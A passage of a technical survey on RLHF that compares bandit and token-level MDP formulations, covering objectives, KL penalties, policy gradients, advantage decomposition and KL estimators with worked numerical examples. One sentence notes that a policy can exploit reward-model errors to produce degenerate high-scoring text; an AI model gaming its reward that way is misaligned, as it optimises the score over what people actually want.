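# Contextual-bandit and token-level MDP formulations of RLHF for language models

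## The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF and two ways to describe it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of its output. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It produces text by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. In RLHF, the model writes responses to prompts, a second network scores each response by predicting how much people would like it, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. This adjustment is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns from rewards for its actions rather than from examples of correct actions.

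To apply an RL algorithm, researchers must define what counts as an action, what situation the learner acts in, and when the reward arrives. For language models, they do this in two ways. In the bandit formulation, the whole response is one action and earns one reward. In the token-level Markov decision process (MDP), each token is an action, and the text written so far is the situation in which the model picks the next one. Researchers currently use both, often in the same paper.

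### The training loop

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, trace the use of RL on language models at scale to InstructGPT, a series of models that OpenAI fine-tuned from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained these models in three steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which GPT-3 was trained to imitate answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is usually called the SFT model.

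Next, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a complete response $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. For each pair in which a labeler preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores then stands for the log-odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other. Only gaps enter the loss, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. OpenAI fixed it by shifting all scores until the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

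The RL stage comes last, and it repeats four operations:

1. Draw a prompt $x$ from a dataset.
2. Sample a response $y$ from the current model, token by token, until it emits an end-of-sequence token or hits a length limit.
3. Compute the reward model's score for the pair.
4. Change the model's parameters so that responses which scored well become more probable and responses which scored badly become less so.

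The loop runs on batches of prompts without human involvement. The roughly 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used at this stage had no human labels, and the reward model, rather than a human labeler, scores the outputs. Labelers preferred the finished 175-billion-parameter model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points).

### The objective

RL texts call the model under training the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. A policy is a probability distribution over actions, and a language model fits the definition whether the actions are tokens or whole responses, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

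$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the response before it.

Maximizing the average score alone works badly, because the reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement and the policy can exploit its errors. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of a course on RLHF, gives repetitive or otherwise degenerate text with a high score as the typical symptom. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from the start of the RL stage and so typically the SFT model. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, the problem is

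$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\, y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the prompt dataset, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy.

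Since the divergence is itself an average over sampled responses, one can fold it into the reward of each sample. An early application to language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), does this:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Suppose training has made a response ten times as probable as it was under the reference model. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the response loses 0.23 from its score. A response that has become less probable gets a small bonus, but the average penalty over the policy's responses is never negative. OpenAI optimized the same penalized score for InstructGPT and, in the main version of the model, added a term that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text. The InstructGPT paper writes the weight of that term as $\gamma$, but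 in nearly all other RL work, and in everything below, $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

### Bandits and Markov decision processes in general

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task that unfolds in steps. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each state and action lead to the next state (the transition), a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step the learner observes the state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the process moves to a new state. The learner tries to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards, where a reward $t$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The horizon is the number of steps in an episode.

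The Markov assumption is that, given the current state and action, the reward and the next state do not depend on anything earlier. This is a strong assumption in many applications. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, point out that one can always make it true by defining the state as the entire history, though that state may be too large to handle. A language model already takes the full text so far as its input at every step, so a state made of that text satisfies the assumption.

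A contextual bandit is an MDP with a horizon of one. The learner observes a state, called the context, takes one action, and receives one reward, and then the episode ends. The action does not affect the next context. For example, a health app of the kind Gazi and colleagues study might decide several times a day whether to send a reminder. It can treat each decision as a separate bandit problem if reminders have no after-effects. But if too many reminders lead people to delete the app, today's action changes tomorrow's state, and modeling that effect requires an MDP with a longer horizon.

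### The two formulations side by side

In the table, $V$ is the vocabulary size and $T$ is the maximum response length in tokens. The prefix is the prompt plus the response tokens generated so far.

| | Bandit formulation | Token-level MDP |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt $x$ | The prefix $(x, y_{<t})$ |
| Action | The complete response $y$ | The next token $y_t$ |
| Transition | None: the episode ends | The new token joins the prefix, with certainty |
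| Reward | One number for the response, with the KL penalty already inside it | The reward model's score at the last token; a share of the KL penalty at every token |
| Horizon | 1 | The number of tokens in the response, at most $T$ |
| Size of the action space | Up to $V^T$ | $V$ |
| Discount factor | Has no role | Usually 1 |

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) illustrates the bandit set-up with a prompt about whether morning or night is the better time to steal from a convenience store. The response is "I really couldn't say, I'm not familiar with stealing convenience store items." In the bandit formulation, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. In the token-level MDP, the first action is the token "I". The prompt followed by "I" is the next state, "really" is the next action, and so on until the end-of-sequence token ends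 the episode. In both formulations, the reward model scores the response once, when it is complete.

The token-level process is an unusual MDP. In most RL problems the environment adds some randomness, as when a robot's wheel slips. Here the transition only appends a token, and Yang and colleagues note that all the randomness therefore comes from the policy. Under either description, the next prompt comes from the dataset and does not depend on what the model has just written, which is why the problem can be called a bandit.

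The bandit formulation has a far larger action space than the token-level MDP. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) puts the number of possible outputs at about $10^{94}$ for a twenty-token sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the number is roughly $10^{4699}$. In a textbook bandit problem, the learner can try each action many times and keep a running average of its reward, which is infeasible at this scale. Learning is still possible because one network produces every response from the same $V$ tokens, so an update after one response also shifts the probabilities of many similar ones. A practical algorithm for the bandit formulation still samples token by token and relies on the product formula above, but it assigns no reward or value to partial responses.

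### Value, advantage, baseline and two algorithms

The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected future reward from state $s$ under the current policy $\pi$ (the subscript distinguishes it from the vocabulary size). In the bandit formulation, it has one value per prompt, which is the average reward of the policy's responses to that prompt. In the token-level MDP, it has a value at every prefix, so it can rise or fall as the response is generated. Nobody can compute it exactly for a language model, but a network called a critic can learn to estimate it.

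The advantage of an action is its expected reward minus the policy's average reward from the same state, $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, where $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If responses to a prompt average a reward of 2 and one response earns 3, that response has an advantage of 1.

A baseline is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward to make its gradient estimate less noisy. The estimate stays correct on average as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. The value function and the mean reward of a batch are both natural choices.

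REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. It samples an action, then moves the parameters in the direction that makes that action more probable, by an amount proportional to the action's reward minus a baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimization) usually adds a learned critic and limits how far a single round of updates can move the policy from the one that generated the samples.

### Where the two descriptions came from

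The token-level description is the older of the two in neural text generation. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) addressed two mismatches between how text generators were trained and how they were used. During training, a network predicted each word from the correct preceding words, but in use it had to continue from its own, possibly mistaken, ones. Training also rewarded single-word predictions, although users cared about whole sentences. The paper treated the network as an agent whose action is the next word and whose reward arrives only at the end of the sequence. The reward was BLEU or ROUGE-2, automatic scores that count overlapping word sequences between an output and a human reference text. The paper trained the network with REINFORCE. Its baseline was a small linear model, effectively a critic over prefixes, that predicted the final reward from the network's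 internal state at each step.

In the same paper, the policy has about 10,000 words to choose from at every step, so one that starts out random almost never produces a good sentence. The paper's method therefore trains the policy on reference texts first, then introduces REINFORCE gradually, beginning with the last two or three words of each sequence. RLHF keeps the important part of this method by starting from a model that already writes well.

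A year later Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, made the critic a full network. They called the candidate next tokens actions and defined the value of an unfinished output as the expected future return if the model continues sampling from there. Unlike in RLHF, their critic received the correct translation as an input, and they could score every partial translation against it to get a reward at each token.

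The bandit description came from work on training translation systems without correct translations. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) proposed learning from a user who only rates the translation shown. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks. In each round the system receives a sentence, samples one translation, obtains one score and updates. The name comes from "one-armed bandit" slot machines, where pulling an arm reveals only what that arm pays. Instead of ratings from users, the experiments used scores computed from reference translations that were withheld from the learner. Learning only from these scores, a French-to-English system gained up to 5.89 BLEU points when it moved to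 a new kind of text.

In this literature, "bandit" describes the feedback, which is a single score for the one output the system tried. The term does not specify how the system generates that output, so it does not exclude a token-level treatment. Nguyen and colleagues state their problem as bandit structured prediction, an extension of contextual bandits in which the action is a structured object such as a sentence. In the same paper, they describe generating a translation as an MDP whose actions are vocabulary words. They first reused the critic of Bahdanau and colleagues, but it gave no reasonable results, which they attributed to the lack of reference translations and intermediate rewards. They succeeded with a critic that estimates the value of each prefix, and they subtracted this estimate from the rating of the finished translation.

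*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to a different source, preference-based RL, which began in 2011. Its best-known early results, from 2017, were on simulated robots and Atari games, which are MDPs in the ordinary sense, with an environment that reacts to each action. When researchers applied the method to text, they took on a problem that translation researchers had already framed as a bandit. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) sees no marked algorithmic difference between the interactive translation systems of 2017 and RLHF on large language models. That seems right about the training loop, but the scale differs, and so does the reward, which in RLHF comes from a trained model rather than directly from a user or a reference text.

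The InstructGPT paper uses both vocabularies. It states that "the environment is a bandit environment", which presents a random customer prompt, receives a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. The next sentence adds a KL penalty "at each token", and the one after that mentions a value function initialized from the reward model. A one-step bandit has no individual tokens at which to apply a penalty. PPO on language models also normally estimates a value at every prefix, so Lambert lists it under the token-level view and REINFORCE under the view that treats the entire completion as one action. "Bandit" most likely refers to the exchange between the policy and the reward model, while the optimizer works on tokens. The paper's formula for the objective contains a single log-ratio for the whole response. By the product rule for probabilities, that log-ratio equals the sum of the per-token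 terms, so the prose and the formula agree on the total penalty and differ only in where along the response it is applied.

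## When the two formulations are the same problem

The agreement between the InstructGPT paper's formula and its prose is one case of a general result. If the model writes one response to a prompt, the only reward comes at the end of the response, and the discount factor is 1, then the bandit and token-level MDP formulations have the same objective, best policy and expected gradient. They still lead to different ways of estimating that gradient from samples, and an example with two-token responses shows how far the estimates can differ.

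### From response probabilities to the policy gradient

Let $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$ be the prefix before token $t$, and let $n$ be the number of tokens in the response $y$. In any MDP, the probability of a path is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. Here each transition only appends the chosen token, so it has probability 1 and drops out. That leaves the product of the token probabilities, which is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and its logarithm is a sum:

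$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t).$$

By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over finite responses is a product of next-token distributions, so a policy that chooses a whole response at once can also choose it token by token, with the same probability for each response. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) objects that a bandit policy maps a prompt to a distribution over sentences and so misses the token-by-token nature of a language model. The bandit notation does hide that structure, but both formulations allow the same policies.

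With a terminal reward, $r_t = 0$ for $t < n$ and $r_n = R(x,y)$, so for $\gamma = 1$ the token-level return is just the response's reward:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \gamma^{t-1} r_t = R(x,y).$$

Both formulations average the same number over the same distribution of responses:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) states this identity under the further assumption that generation ends with probability 1, which a maximum response length guarantees. Since $J$ is the same function of $\theta$ in both formulations, its gradient and maximizers are also the same.

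For the KL-penalized objective, the shared optimum has an explicit form. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, take it from earlier work on MDPs with a random starting state and deterministic transitions. The best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x)$$

for every response, where $V^*(x)$ is the highest average penalized reward that any policy can reach from the prompt. This solves the token-level problem, yet only whole responses and the prompt appear in it.

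The gradient of $J$ follows from the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The first expression is the bandit gradient. Substituting the sum of log-probabilities gives the second, in which every token's term carries the full reward. The token-level MDP has its own standard formula, the policy gradient theorem, which weights each token by its advantage:

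$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} A(s_t,y_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Two steps lead from one formula to the other. Once the model has chosen $y_t$, only the later tokens are still random, and $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$ does not depend on them. Averaging over them replaces $R(x,y)$ with $Q(s_t,y_t)$, the expected reward after that token. One can then subtract $V(s_t)$, because a number that depends only on the prefix contributes nothing on average:

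$$\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t) = \nabla\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t) = \nabla 1 = 0,$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The same fact disposes of a worry about the KL penalty, which sits inside $R$ and itself depends on $\theta$. Its derivative is $-\beta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which also averages to zero, so the formulas need no extra term.

Cai reaches the same result from the opposite direction, by expanding the value of the prompt one token at a time, and concludes that the bandit is the more natural description of RLHF. The resulting gradient is correct, but the intermediate lines omit the average over prefixes. That average is needed because the tokens are random, even though each transition is deterministic once its token is known.

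### How token-level advantages add up

The advantages in the two formulations are also linked, and this link holds for every single response. Because the next prefix is certain once the token is chosen, the advantage of a token is the change in value that it causes:

$$A(s_t,y_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \ \text{ for } t<n, \qquad A(s_n,y_n) = R(x,y) - V(s_n).$$

Adding these up, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the ends survive:

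$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} A(s_t,y_t) = R(x,y) - V(x).$$

The right-hand side is the response-level advantage. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) proves the general version for deterministic environments, allowing rewards at any step and any discount factor. The result holds along paths generated by any policy.

When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value of a prefix is the probability that the model will succeed from there. The sum is then the change in that probability from the prompt to the end of the response, where it is 0 or 1. *OPPO* (2026), which describes a method for assigning credit to tokens, calls the equation a "budget identity". Exact token-level advantages divide a response's total credit, $R(x,y) - V(x)$, among its tokens. The method's advantages add up to this total only approximately, because it keeps its probability estimates strictly between 0 and 1.

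For a single response, token advantages with the same total can give different gradients, because each token's advantage multiplies a different gradient vector. *VETTA* (2026) points out that credits that sum to zero can still move the parameters. The two gradient formulas agree only after averaging over responses.

### An example with two-token responses

In a simple example, the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every response is exactly two tokens long. The response AA has a reward of 1, and the other three have a reward of 0. The current policy generates A as the first token with probability 0.5. It generates A as the second token with probability 0.8 if the first was A and 0.5 if the first was B.

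The value of the prefix A is 0.8, the chance that another A follows. The value of the prefix B is 0, since no response that starts with B earns anything. The value of the prompt is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.4$. From these three numbers come all the advantages:

| Response | Probability | Reward | Response-level advantage | First token's advantage | Second token's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
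| AA | 0.40 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| AB | 0.10 | 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

In each row, the two token-level advantages add up to the response-level advantage. Response AB failed, so its response-level advantage is −0.4, and an algorithm that assigns this value to both tokens makes the opening A less probable. But A was a good choice, since it raised the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. The second token, B, then reduced that chance to 0. The token-level advantages are therefore +0.4 for A and −0.8 for B.

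The response-level estimate is still right on average. Suppose the policy picks A as the first token with probability $P(\text{A first}) = \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the logit $z$ is 0. The derivative of the first token's log-probability with respect to $z$ is +0.5 if the token is A and −0.5 if it is B. The expected reward is $0.8\,\sigma(z)$, and $\sigma$ has slope 0.25 at zero, so the true gradient is $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$.

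With the response-level advantage, a sample contributes one of three amounts to this gradient:

- AA contributes $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, with probability 0.4.
- AB contributes $-0.4 \times 0.5 = -0.2$, with probability 0.1.
- BA and BB each contribute $-0.4 \times -0.5 = 0.2$, with a joint probability of 0.5.

The mean is $0.12 - 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.2$, the correct value. The mean square is 0.06, so the variance is $0.06 - 0.2^2 = 0.02$. With exact token-level advantages, a first A contributes $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ and a first B contributes $-0.4 \times -0.5 = 0.2$. Every sample equals the correct value, so the variance is 0.

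The difference of 0.02 comes entirely from whether the second token after an A is A or B. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, split the variance of a policy gradient into three parts, which come from the states the samples visit, the action the policy draws there, and what happens afterwards. For the first token, the prompt is the only state and both actions have the same average contribution, 0.2, so all the variance comes from what happens afterwards. An exact value for the prefix A removes this variance by replacing the random outcome with its average.

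Token-level values do not always reduce variance. The policy has two more logits, one for the second token after an A and one for the second token after a B. The next table covers all three logits and adds an estimator between the other two. This estimator subtracts the value of the current prefix from the actual reward, as PPO does when its critic serves only as a baseline.

| Logit | Mean gradient (all three) | Variance with $R - V(x)$ on every token | Variance with $R - V(s_t)$ | Variance with the exact advantage |
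|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.20 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0 |
| Second token after A | 0.08 | 0.0096 | 0.0352 | 0.0352 |
| Second token after B | 0 | 0.0200 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 0.0496 | 0.0552 | 0.0352 |

Exact advantages have the lowest total, but for the second token after an A they are more than three times as noisy as the response-level advantage. The estimator with the prefix value as a baseline has the highest total of the three, even though its values are exact.

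This is because the average reward is usually not the best baseline. Han and Hu restate a 2004 result for the baseline that minimizes variance, which weights each reward by the squared length of the sample's gradient vector. After an A, the log-probability derivative is −0.8 for the rare token B and 0.2 for the common token A. Their squares are 0.64 and 0.04, so the failures get most of the weight and the best baseline is 0.2. The prompt's value of 0.4 happens to be closer to 0.2 than the prefix's value of 0.8.

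The two formulations share a target but differ in the natural choice of estimator. The bandit formulation has a single value per prompt, which suggests one advantage for the whole response, while the token-level MDP has a value at every prefix, which suggests one advantage per token, but neither choice is required. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the final rewards of a group of responses and the approximate size of their gradients to compute a different baseline for each token position, without training a critic.

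In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue for the bandit view on the grounds that modeling partial responses is unnecessary in RLHF because only complete responses earn a true reward. They are right about the objective, since $J$ can be written without partial responses. But the example suggests that partial responses can still be useful for estimating the gradient if their values are known.

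The same distinction applies to a recent experiment with reasoning models. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats mathematical problem-solving as a bandit problem. It trains a critic to predict only the chance of solving the prompt, and gives every token the advantage $R - V(x)$. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average score over five mathematics benchmarks was 48.06, against 44.06 for ordinary token-level PPO. With 7 billion parameters, it was 58.11 against 56.44.

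Wang and colleagues credit the bandit formulation for the gain. But both methods used the same 0-or-1 reward, with no KL penalty or discounting, and the PPO critic acted only as a baseline. The two methods therefore had the same objective and, apart from PPO's clipping, which limits the size of updates, the same expected gradient. The gain is evidence for an estimator, and it must come from the noise in the gradient estimates, from clipping, or from how well each critic learned its task.

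### Conditions for the equivalence

The result depends on five conditions. The discount factor, the rewards and the transitions are part of the problem's definition, so changing them can change the objective or how the return is decomposed. Critics and old data don't change the objective, but they can make the algorithm follow a different gradient.

1. The discount factor is 1. Under the usual definition, which *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) gives, a terminal reward after $n$ tokens is multiplied by $\gamma^{n-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.37 after 100 tokens and 0.14 after 200. The token-level MDP then favors the shorter of two equally good responses, while the bandit is indifferent. In the two-token example discounting would be harmless, because all responses have the same length and the factor is the same for each. One can also restore the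 equivalence by putting the factor $\gamma^{n-1}$ into the response-level score.

2. The response-level score contains every reward. *DPO Meets PPO* names token-level rewards as the main difference between the formulations, but rewards at individual tokens do no harm by themselves. The per-token shares of the KL penalty are harmless, for example, because the response-level reward already includes their sum. The formulations come apart when the token-level problem has a reward that the bandit lacks. Suppose a first B earned a bonus of 1. The gradient for the first-token logit would change from 0.2 to $0.25 \times (0.8 - 1) = -0.05$, and a bandit that scored only AA would push the opposite way.

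The algorithm must also credit each token with the rewards that come after it. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows, for a method that gives each token its own reward, that ignoring later rewards generally biases the gradient relative to the response-level objective. An algorithm can also ignore later tokens in the KL penalty. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), a response-level penalty on a token includes the log-ratios of that token and all the tokens that follow, whereas the token-level version includes only the token's own.

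3. The model writes everything after the prompt. Kaufmann and colleagues see the main appeal of the bandit formulation in the fact that deterministic transitions leave no dynamics to explore. Replies from users or tools remove that certainty, as *SeeUPO* (2026) notes for multi-turn interaction. The advantages then no longer add up to $R - V(x)$, and Pan and Schölkopf show that the missing part is luck. Suppose a tool, rather than the model, supplied the second token in the example, with the same probabilities. For AB, the model's only action has an advantage of +0.4, and the remaining −0.8 is bad luck.

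4. Learned values either are exact or serve only as baselines. Tucker and colleagues note that bias appears when a critic's estimate replaces the rewards still to come. If a critic put the value of prefix A at 0.5 and that of B at 0.1, and the algorithm used those numbers in place of the outcome, the mean gradient for the first token would be 0.1 instead of 0.2. Errors of this kind are common. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, compared the critic in standard PPO with estimates from repeated sampling. It predicted the direction in which the value changed along a response 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last.

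5. The samples come from the current policy. When an older policy wrote them, the algorithm can reweight them with importance ratios, and the two formulations suggest different ones. Han and Hu show that a ratio for the whole response recovers the gradient of $J$, while separate ratios for each token give the gradient of a surrogate objective that keeps the old policy's prefixes and advantages. Suppose training has since raised the probability of A after A from 0.8 to 0.9 and changed nothing else. The true gradient for the first-token logit is now $0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.225$, and response-level ratios give this on average. Token-level ratios still give 0.2. The price of the response-level ratio is variance, because it multiplies as many token ratios as the response has tokens.

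## Rewards, the KL penalty and discounting at the level of tokens

If we treat each token as an action, we have to decide how to divide the KL penalty among the tokens and how much a late reward should count for an early token. These questions do not come up in a bandit, and some of the answers change what the model learns.

### The reward for each token

Let $\rho_t$ be the log-ratio of the token at position $t$, which measures how much more probable training has made that token at its prefix $s_t$:

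$$\rho_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

For a response of $n$ tokens, the reward that PPO works with is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta\rho_t & \text{if } t<n,\\ r(x,y)-\beta\rho_n & \text{if } t=n.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a response has four tokens, the reward model scores it 1.5, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The last column below gives each token's return, the sum of the rewards from that token to the end.

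| Token | Log-ratio $\rho_t$ | Reward $r_t$ | Return from this token on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.04 | 1.36 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.01 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.09 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.5 − 0.02 = 1.48 | 1.48 |

The first return, 1.36, is the penalized score $R(x,y)$ that the bandit formulation assigns to the whole response. The later returns differ a little because they exclude the penalties on earlier tokens. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that PPO's critic therefore learns to predict the score minus the penalties still to come.

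RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) uses the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt as its baseline. It adds up the penalties first and gives all four tokens the same 1.36, minus the baseline. The fourth token's signal therefore includes the penalties from the first three. Those penalties are already fixed when the model picks the fourth token, so including them adds noise to the gradient estimate but doesn't change its expected value.

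Reward models give unpredictable scores to text that breaks off, so Lambert recommends scoring only responses that reach an end-of-sequence token and penalizing those that hit the length limit first.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) includes only $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)$ in the per-token reward, plus the score at the last token. The other term of the log-ratio, $-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$, appears in the objective as an entropy bonus, since entropy is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$. The expected total is the same as when the reward contains the whole log-ratio, so both versions define the same problem.

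### A reward learned from whole responses

Rafailov and colleagues see an "interesting contradiction" in this set-up. The reward model learns to give each response a single score, as in a bandit, but PPO then estimates values and makes updates token by token.

The parts of this mixture are compatible. In the same paper, Rafailov and colleagues give a token-level version of the preference model, in which the probability that a labeler prefers one response to another depends on the difference between their summed token rewards. Putting the whole score on the last token is one way to assign those rewards. When $\gamma = 1$, PPO maximizes the expected value of the same sum, minus the KL penalty, so the reward model and PPO use the same measure of response quality.

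This leaves out information about individual tokens. Any other division of the score among the tokens would fit the labelers' choices equally well, and methods that learn dense rewards start from this fact. When the whole score is on the last token, the critic has to learn from finished responses which prefixes tend to lead to high scores.

The agreement also depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma$ below 1, PPO would maximize a discounted sum of rewards, but the reward model has learned to predict preferences from the undiscounted sum.

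### The KL penalty in the reward or in the loss

PPO and RLOO usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward. The log-ratio then multiplies $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ in the update as a constant, like any other reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm common in training reasoning models, has no critic and instead compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. It adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term and differentiates that term directly.

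Where the KL penalty is applied affects its strength. Lambert's PPO code combines the score and the penalty before rescaling the advantages, so their relative weight stays at $\beta$. GRPO divides only the scores by their standard deviation within the group. If that standard deviation is 0.5, the penalty has half as much weight relative to the scores. GRPO also adds the KL term outside PPO-style clipping, so the penalty still pulls the policy toward the reference model at tokens where clipping has set the reward gradient to zero.

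More seriously, the same estimate of the divergence can work in the reward and fail in the loss. The simplest estimate is the log-ratio $\rho_t$, usually called K1. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), K1 gives an unbiased gradient in the reward, but its gradient in the loss is zero on average. In the loss, the program differentiates $\log\pi_\theta - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the sampled token. The reference model is frozen, so the result is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. The penalty then adds noise to training without restraining the policy.

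Two other estimates avoid that failure, but each has its own flaw. The next table applies all three to one prefix with two possible tokens, A and B. The policy gives A a probability of 0.8, and the reference model gives it 0.5. The true divergence is 0.193, and its derivative with respect to the logit of A is 0.222.

| Estimate | Formula | Average value | Average gradient when placed in the loss |
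|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | $\rho$ | 0.193 | 0 |
| K2 | $\rho^2/2$ | 0.172 | 0.222 |
| K3 | $\rho + e^{-\rho} - 1$ | 0.193 | 0.300 |

K2 has the right gradient but the wrong value. GRPO uses K3, whose value is right but whose gradient is that of the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. This divergence is largest when the policy gives little probability to tokens that the reference model would often produce. A researcher who monitors K3 during training therefore sees a correct estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, while the optimizer reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$.

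*EMA Policy Gradient* repairs K1 and K3 by multiplying each estimate by the token's probability divided by a frozen copy of that probability. This factor equals 1, so the estimate's value stays the same, but differentiating the factor restores the missing part of the gradient. For K1, the method also freezes the log-ratio. With these changes, both estimates would give 0.222 in the table.

### What each token pays for

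Even with a correct estimate at every token, a KL term in the loss can give a different gradient from a KL term in the reward. The reason is that a token affects the text after it. *EMA Policy Gradient* derives the difference by expanding the gradient of the response-level divergence. Let $\omega_t = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$. The log-ratio of the response is the sum of the $\rho_m$, and the gradient of its log-probability is the sum of the $\omega_t$, so

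$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{n}\rho_m\Big)\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{n}\omega_t\Big)\Big].$$

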